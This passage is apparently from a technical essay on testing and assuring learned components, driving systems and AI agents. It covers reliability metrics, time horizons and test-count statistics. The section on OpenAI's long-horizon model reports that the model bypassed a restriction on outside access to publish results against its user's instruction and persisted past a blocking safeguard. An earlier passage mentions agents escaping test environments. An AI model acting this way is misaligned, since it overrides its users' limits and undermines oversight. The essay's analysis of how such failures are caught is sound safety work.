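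The metrics' advantage is also less clear in practice than in theory. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors in turn in the same driving system, on 36 routes in CARLA. All the offline metrics correlated highly with driving outcomes, but the planner-centric ones correlated less strongly than those based on average precision. These results support component tests more than the steering experiments did. One possible reason is that all 16 detectors worked with the same driving system, which could compensate for some of their mistakes. The study recommends offline metrics for rough comparisons between models, but an assurance case would require much more of them.

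### SMIRK, a safety case for a pedestrian detector

Another way to connect a component's test to the system is to derive the component's requirements from the system's. Markus Borg and colleagues did this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. It must brake when, and only when, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar tracks objects and estimates the time to a collision, and the detector uses camera images to decide whether an object is a pedestrian.

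Borg and colleagues derived a requirement for the detector from the system's requirement: the detector must recognise pedestrians when the radar reports that a collision is near. They made this testable by setting limits on missed pedestrians, false alarms, position errors and processing time. One limit applies to misses within a short run of consecutive images, which a simple miss rate would not capture. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images. If the misses are scattered, it still sees each pedestrian in most images as the car approaches, and the car can brake. If it instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every image, perhaps someone in dark clothes, the car may never brake for that person.

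The detector's requirement is conditional, like the record retriever's contract. It does not apply to pedestrians whom the radar misses, so they need a separate argument. The case covers only a deliberately narrow set of simulated driving conditions and does not extend to the safety of the complete system in a real car on a public road.

### Open-loop scores since 2025

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested whether better offline scores can close the gap. On a harder benchmark, it retested two scores that had done well in Codevilla and colleagues' 2018 tests of networks that controlled only the steering. Their correlations with an overall driving score were 0.22 and 0.56. The paper's new metric reached 0.69, which was 0.08 higher than any earlier one. The paper attributes the drop in the older scores' correlations to the 2018 tests being too simple. If so, the link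 between a component's score and the system's performance depends on driving conditions, just as reliability depends on the operational profile, and developers can't measure that link once and assume it holds everywhere.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results from two benchmarks for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. The open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, judges a single four-second path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has simulated cars complete 220 short routes in traffic that reacts to them. The older kind of score, distance from a human driver's path, did not reliably predict the closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven planners, although the figures in their table seem to give only −0.14. The correlation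 for a useful score would be close to −1, because a smaller distance is supposed to mean better driving.

NAVSIM's own score did much better. It is

$$\mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C} + 5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a plan that scores zero on either gets nothing for comfort or progress. Over eight planners, the rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90. With so few planners, an approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

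The main exception was the planner SafeDrive, which had the best results on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Bench2Drive ranking to penalties for driving too slowly, but this explanation is doubtful because they also say that the protocol behind these closed-loop scores counts slow driving separately. If slowness were the cause, a reviewer would have to ask whether the closed-loop score was suitable for a safety claim, since a slow car may still be safe.

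A high rank correlation helps developers choose between planners, but it doesn't show that the best one is good enough. The planner with the highest NAVSIM score, 93.5 out of 100, completed only 60% of the closed-loop routes without an infraction. The planner that drove best scored 92.0 on NAVSIM and completed 70%. Developers who compare versions of a single design may be able to rely more on open-loop results. As Wang and colleagues recount, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo found in 2025 that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models, but this relationship doesn't hold across different designs.

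Two surveys explain why some gap is likely to remain. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. If a car cuts in sharply during a replay, the car behind it continues as recorded, so the manoeuvre may look safe, whereas in a closed-loop test the driver behind might brake or swerve. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to what the expert did. It describes scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and recommends also running at least one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

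### From the simulator to the road

In most of these experiments, the closed-loop result comes from a simulator. An argument that uses it needs a further sideclaim that the simulated cameras, car and traffic resemble the real ones in every way that affects the result.

Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles, and compared each network's average error on the two. The averages were within 2.5 degrees of each other in 95.6% of pairs for Autumn, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images were a reliable alternative to real ones. Their tolerance is generous, though, because 2.5 degrees is also the limit for passing the offline test. A network with an average error of 1 degree on real images and 3 degrees on simulated ones would pass on the real images and fail on the simulated ones, but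 they would still count the results as consistent.

Stocco and colleagues considered the matched images too dissimilar, so they used a neural network to redraw real images in the style of their simulator. The average differences in error were again small. But for the version of Autumn trained on real images, the difference stayed below the threshold in only 39% of drives, compared with 90% for Chauffeur. The average difference can therefore be small even when there is frequent disagreement on individual drives, which testers use a simulator to judge.

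Both checks concern how a network interprets images and don't test the simulated brakes, tyres or drivers. The evidence for whole drives is thinner. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of virtual and physical tests that found a transferability of 60%. In their own experiment, the offline test raised no false alarms in simulation but nine with the physical car. That car travelled at about 5 km/h on a printed mat, so the result may not hold for a full-sized car. Ul Haq and colleagues support simulation by citing research on outdoor robots, in which simulated tests revealed most of the faults known from field trials and some that those trials could not have found.

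The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop scores do not settle this question, because they also measure driving in simulation. Engineers could test the simulator itself as a component by repeating a sample of simulated drives on a closed track and comparing each pair of outcomes. The most dangerous situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, are the hardest to repeat realistically, so the argument would depend most on the simulator in those situations.

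## From single steps to whole tasks in AI agents

A steering network's output changes what its camera sees next, and an AI agent's output can change far more. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program, called a scaffold, runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a database update. The scaffold carries it out with a software tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Many agents also have a memory, which holds notes from earlier steps or even earlier days.

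Suppose the hospital turns its referral assistant into an agent that handles each letter from start to finish. It reads the letter, looks up the patient's history, asks the family doctor for missing test results, decides the urgency, books the appointment and writes to the patient. If it confuses two patients with the same name at the start, it will ask the wrong doctor for results and book an appointment based on the wrong history. It may also save a note that misleads it when the next letter arrives. Testing each action on correct inputs would not reveal these errors. But the agent might also notice that the patient's age doesn't fit the letter, and go back. Its success rate on whole letters can therefore be lower or higher than the formula for parts in series predicts, so the hospital has to measure it.

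### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers who run an agent several times on the same task can report two very different figures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and the other, pass^k, is the probability that all of them do. If every run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

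If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, then in eight independent runs it succeeds at least once with probability 99.999999% and every time with probability 43%. A mathematician who can check proofs needs only one good run, but a hospital using an agent to book appointments can't pick the best of eight runs afterwards, because each run books a real appointment.

The 43% figure assumes that every task has the same 90% success rate. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but it gets all eight runs of a task right 58% of the time. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, both pass@8 and pass^8 are 90%. Yet all these agents have the same 43% chance of handling eight different, randomly chosen letters without a mistake, provided that their failures on different letters are independent. Repeated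 runs of one task measure consistency, which is useful because if an agent always fails on the same kind of letter, the hospital can learn to send that kind to a nurse.

Real agents are more consistent than the simple formula implies. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian, who looked at data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. They observed that an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while independent runs would have done so in only about 60%.

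Testers also need at least $k$ runs of a task to use the usual unbiased estimate of pass^k, which is $\binom{y}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for an agent that succeeds in $y$ of $n$ runs. With nine successes in ten runs and $k=8$, this estimate is $9/45$, or 20%, while $(y/n)^k$ is $0.9^8$, or 43%. An unbiased estimate from ten runs of one task is very rough, but averaging such estimates over many tasks gives a sound figure. Averaging $(y/n)^k$ instead gives a figure that is too high.

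### Twelve measures of reliability

Most published scores for agents come from a single run of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what such scores leave out. It defines "reliability" more broadly than the probability of working without failure, dividing it into four dimensions with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

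| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; kinds of action; order of actions; use of resources | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changes in the environment; rewording of the instructions | Divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then compare its answer with the outcome |
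| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm | Have a language model read the record of each run, look for violations and grade them |

For consistency of outcomes, let $p$ be the share of an agent's runs that succeed on one task. The score for that task works out as

$$1 - 4p(1-p),$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three of five runs. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability, so an agent that fails at everything counts as perfectly consistent. With only five runs, the score is also somewhat inflated, because an agent whose success on every task depended on a fair coin would average 0.2 rather than 0.

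The difference between calibration and discrimination matters if people will be checking an agent's doubtful cases. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the tasks it got wrong. The hospital's nurse would need discrimination to find them, meaning that the agent is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

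Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one overall figure. They report safety separately, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They repeated every task, reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability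 of 20% and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The components of the score also moved differently:

- Consistency of outcomes stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
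- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but some lost accuracy when the same request came in different words.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

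The scoring may explain part of the lag. Scores for handling tool faults and changed formats were already near the maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. Outcome consistency can even fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time, its true consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that is always right would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictably they fail.

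The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and GPT-4o judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where they could. In normal use, with more randomness, the agents might be even less consistent. The agents often failed to repeat a success. This finding doesn't depend on the overall score, and it alone makes a single successful run weak evidence for an assurance case.

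### What counts as a failure, and out of how many

An agent can finish its task and still do damage along the way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a perspective paper by Pan, Hong and Xie (September 2026), therefore sorts failures into four levels. A technical component can fail, such as when a model gives a wrong answer. The operating loop can fail, such as by relying on an outdated memory or retrying without end. The agent's conduct can fail when it goes beyond what its user authorised. Finally, a network of agents or its human oversight can fail. One incident may involve all four levels. In some cybersecurity evaluations, for example, an agent escaped its test environment, continued past the intended limits and affected real systems, which also exposed weak oversight of the evaluation.

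A proposed stricter version of pass^k also requires every run to leave the stored data correct and cause no side effects. If the hospital's agent books the right appointment but cancels another patient's to make room, the run fails. A right answer also counts as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. But a run succeeds if the agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case over to a person. That is sensible for safety, but an agent that handed over every letter would look perfectly reliable, so the hospital would also have to count the handovers.

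Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that they fail independently. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, much like the language models that chose the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests.

They also point out that a count of failures is of little use without a record of how much the system was used. In Californian road tests between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but the rate per thousand miles was 0.083 for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox. For AI agents, usage might be measured in hours of work or tool calls instead of miles. Pan and colleagues found no public field record that tracks both agents' failures and their usage over time, so they conclude that nobody can yet estimate agents' failure rates in the field from the published incidents.

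### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's measurements show how success changes with the length of a task. Its researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed people with the relevant skills on them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that it is expected to complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. This is equivalent to

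$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Then

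$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and $h$ is the agent's half-life. Such a curve would arise if a long task were a series of subtasks, all of which the agent had to complete. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the model were right, people could use an agent's 50% horizon to calculate its success rate at any other length.

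In particular, the 80% horizon would always be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 32\%$$

of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the prediction was 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error.

Ord's constant-rate model fits a later AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. On the original suite of tasks, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that figure, the constant-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the constant-rate model predicts a 94% success rate rather than 80%.

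*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the decline in success on longer tasks differently, treating duration as a measure of difficulty instead of a count of steps. The Bradley–Terry model rates chess players by the odds that one beats another, and here the two players are the agent and the task. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability $h/(h+t)$, which is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is almost exactly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so this version fails too. METR's curve can match both models only because it has a second parameter, $\beta$, which has to be about 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5.

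The value of component tests depends on why long tasks are hard. If a long task is a chain of short ones, we can learn a lot about the whole by testing the short ones. But if long tasks are harder in themselves, an agent could pass every short test and still lack an ability that only the long tasks require.

Ord later changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now thinks that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. An agent that has got through the early part would then be less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. Agents would also succeed less often than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and more often on longer ones.

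But the same curve can appear when no agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 50 minutes. Together they give a 50% horizon of about 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes, or 21% of it, well below Ord's 32%. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard ones, while nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that whenever METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is 9%, so its curve doesn't show which of these is true.

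Repeated runs can provide more information about whether failure rates fall during a task. If a task has a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed on two runs of $t$ minutes as on one run of $2t$ minutes. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, and so of any mixture. In the example above, an agent succeeds on 59% of tasks lasting 100 minutes, and it succeeds twice in a row on 59% of tasks lasting 50 minutes. If failure rates fell during a task, the agent would be less likely to fail in the second half of a long run than in a new short run, so it would succeed more often on one long run than on two short ones.

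Zhao compared runs from different batches in METR's original data and found that all five frontier models succeeded twice in a row at a given task length more often than once at double that length. This is evidence against falling failure rates. In METR's revised suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Merlet Echavarría's analysis, which Zhao cites, is also evidence against falling failure rates. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

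Zhao's test itself assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Researchers can't check the second assumption with METR's data because no task in the data appears at two lengths. The time a task takes humans may also be a loose measure of its difficulty for an AI agent, in which case an apparent rise in the failure rate could come from differences between tasks. Zhao suggests that researchers settle this by testing agents on several lengths of the same task.

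This disagreement is largest at the high success rates an assurance case needs. The hospital would want a rate of 99% or more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of a little over 4 minutes. METR's curve, drawn through both of its published horizons, gives about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and neither is good evidence of what the agent can do 99% of the time. METR's tasks are also unlike much real work, because a program can score every one of them, no other agents take part and resources are plentiful.

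### What OpenAI's tests missed

Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something its user did not want. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work without supervision for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes limited, monitored use of the model by some of the company's staff. The monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations before deployment had not detected, and OpenAI stopped access to the model.

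The failures involved persistence. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for another way. In one case, its user told it to report results only on an internal channel, while the general task instructions said to publish them. It got past a restriction on outside access and published them. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and continued after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

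Many of the existing safeguards judged one action at a time. This amounts to a decomposition argument, which assumes that a sequence is acceptable if each of its actions is. That assumption could fail for the hospital's agent even without any bad intent. The agent is allowed to look at the calendar, move a routine appointment and offer the free slot to someone else. But if it does all three 40 times in a week and moves the same patient's appointment each time, that patient never sees a doctor.

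OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, so that the tests would resemble real use in content and length. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

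This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often the failures occurred or how many the monitor caught. Evaluations built from past incidents are best at finding repeats of them, and OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Its case resembles Ariane 5, where a more powerful rocket put old software in conditions it had never run in. Tests that were adequate for a model that gives up early may not include the situations that a more persistent model creates.

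### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

Engineers call the specific item they test the test article. Its test results apply to the system in service only if that system resembles the test article in the ways that matter, and an agent can change after testing even if nobody changes its software. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for agents that help commanders track forces and plan operations. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that the properties that make agents useful weaken all eight assumptions.

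Testers usually assume, for example, that a result stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When one watch of officers relieves another, the agent's memory carries over both its observations and its inferences, and the new officers can't tell which is which. The stored inferences affect what the agent does next, but they didn't exist when it was tested. The software version is still the same, so the usual rules don't require a new test. The navy could freeze the memory, but it would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

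Another assumption is that a component's own test is a good guide to how it will behave within the system. In a planning scenario, one agent works out supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans the collection of intelligence. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the three may be based on conflicting assumptions about where the forces will be and when. The conflict arises only when a coordinating agent combines the plans. Staff officers would once have noticed it while talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

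Testing the complete group of agents does not automatically solve this. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven of the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Testers who ran such a system once or twice before and after a change could easily mistake chance for improvement. They would first need to repeat the same test enough times to know how much the results vary.

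The paper's argument is mainly theoretical. Richard and colleagues did no experiments, worked from public documents and acknowledge that military programmes may have unpublished ways of dealing with these problems. Their scenarios show how a test result could fail to transfer, but not how often this happens. OpenAI's experience is at least one real case in which testing before deployment missed something that became clear once the system was in use.

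They recommend claims narrow enough for evidence to support: that the agent is suitable for one defined role, that testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even when the final answer looks right, and that a separate program checks the most consequential actions before they take effect. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in use, and every result would need an expiry condition and a person responsible for it. At the hospital, the agent's test results might expire when it gains a new tool, when its supplier updates the language model, or when it has accumulated three months of memory, whichever comes first.

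## How much end-to-end testing a reliability claim needs

An end-to-end test needs no decomposition argument, but a strong claim about a rare failure takes a great many trials.

### Counting tests

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the referral assistant fails on fewer than one letter in 1,000. If its true probability of failure on demand is $p$, it will get through $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, testers choose $n$ so that an assistant exactly at the limit, $p = 0.001$, would pass at most 5% of the time:

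$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

They therefore need 2,995 letters without a failure. For small $p$, the formula is close to $3/p$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after $n$ tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above that limit would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is good enough.

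Testers need 4,742 letters to allow one failure and about 6,300 to allow two. If one letter in a test of 2,995 goes wrong, the result supports a claim of only about one failure in 630. Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they plan for none but extend the test to 4,742 letters after the first failure, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

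A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. An assistant that fails on one letter in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 letters. The problem is worse for the hospital's earlier target of assigning the wrong urgency to at most 1% of letters. That target needs only 299 letters without an error, but an assistant with the 0.59% error rate calculated from the component tests would pass only 17% of the time. It is better to test 3,000 letters and allow up to 20 errors. An assistant with an error rate of 1% then passes less than 4% of the time, and one at 0.59% passes about 75% of the time. If the checker catches fewer errors than its own test suggested and 2.4% of letters still have the wrong urgency, the test should find about 72 errors, and the assistant will almost certainly fail. This test is feasible, and it would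 expose the checker's weakness without anyone having to guess its cause.

### Where testing becomes impracticable

A claim that is ten times stronger needs ten times as much evidence.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 letters | 299 letters |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 letters | 2,995 letters |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 letters | 29,956 letters |
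| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row is a requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

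Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If it only just meets that requirement, a single copy would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten copies running side by side would take an average of 114,000 years to produce a first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

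Fixing faults during the test and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rates as its programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and each later fix removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

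These limits are less severe for systems that people use only occasionally, because testers can run them faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one with a single input a month. Testers can likewise feed the referral assistant a year's letters in a few days. But a specialist would still have to judge the answers, which would take 150 hours for 2,995 letters at three minutes each.

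Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers should avoid designs that require such extreme reliability from software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Civil aviation's software certification guidelines set no numerical failure rate because no available method was trusted to verify one. Manufacturers instead had to follow good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of the assurance needed.

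### Counting miles

Road safety is a good test case for these limits because human drivers provide a benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

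That is the best case, in which no one dies. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers but some people do die, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. That would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Less serious events are more common, so they need less driving. For reported injuries, the fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles in the best case and 161 million to demonstrate the 20% improvement. For reported crashes, it would have to drive 1.6 million and 65 million.

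Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would only show that the death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but an assessor would need evidence that the simulator is realistic to count those.

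Crash rates can be compared much sooner, but the result depends on what counts as a crash. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015, or roughly 850 per 100 million miles. Only four were serious enough for an official report in California, which is about 310 per 100 million miles. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or an estimated 382 including unreported ones. Google's cars therefore look worse than human drivers on reported crashes, but better if their reported crashes are mistakenly compared with the human estimate that includes unreported ones. Four crashes are also too few for a conclusion, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 790 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09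 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars became safer.

In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones objected on a mailing list to the report's assumption of only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles that the report says are needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe. Aviation authorities can see afterwards that most airliners had few accidents, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but his 100,000 cars would have exposed the public to the risk before anyone knew its size.

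### Inputs, independence and the judge

The figure of 2,995 assumes that testers draw letters at random from the operational profile. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to make test data representative of the system's purpose but also to cover every important category, with extra edge cases where the risk is high. This advice is sensible, but extra edge cases change the calculation. Suppose 5% of the hospital's letters are handwritten and testers make them half of the test. Only about 1,500 of the test letters are then typed, and a test without failures supports a claim of roughly one failure in 500 letters instead of one in 1,000.

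Oversampling is the right choice when the claim is about the rare cases. The hospital probably cares most about emergencies that the assistant marks as routine. If 2% of letters are emergencies, a random sample of 2,995 letters contains about 60 of them, and 60 correct answers show only that the assistant misses fewer than about 5% of emergencies. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 emergency letters, which would take a random sample of about 150,000 letters to find.

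The tests must also be independent. Singapore AISI suggests generating test data by varying good examples. If testers turn 100 real letters into 2,995 by rewording them, and the assistant's success depends on the medical case rather than the wording, they have in effect run only 100 tests. They can then claim a failure rate below 3%, not below 0.1%. Trials are also not independent if the assistant remembers earlier ones.

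A long run of successes is not enough to show whether trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor of a driverless car who doubts that successive miles are independent. In its model, confidence in the car can eventually approach certainty if some failures occur, which is counterintuitive. This may be because a few scattered failures suggest that the car's successes do not simply come in long streaks.

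Testers need more results if the judge misses some failures. They need 3,744 results marked correct if the judge detects 80% of wrong urgencies, and about 5,350 if it detects 56%, the rate in the earlier example of two language models with correlated errors. Singapore AISI warns that language-model judges can be inconsistent between runs and may have the same biases as the system they judge. It considers human evaluation the most reliable method, though hard to do at scale.

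Seeing the outcome may not be enough to tell whether the system was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe stop doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that failure counts that don't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. At the hospital, "four wrong urgencies" could mean four patients seen too early or four seen too late.

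### What component evidence can contribute

Bayesian inference lets the hospital use what it knew about the assistant before the end-to-end test. Assessors state a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version for a continuously running system, the prior includes a number of hours that adds to the hours of testing.

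For separate letters, the simplest equivalent is a prior in which the failure rate exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^m$. After $n$ tests without a failure, that probability becomes

$$(1-x)^{m+n},$$

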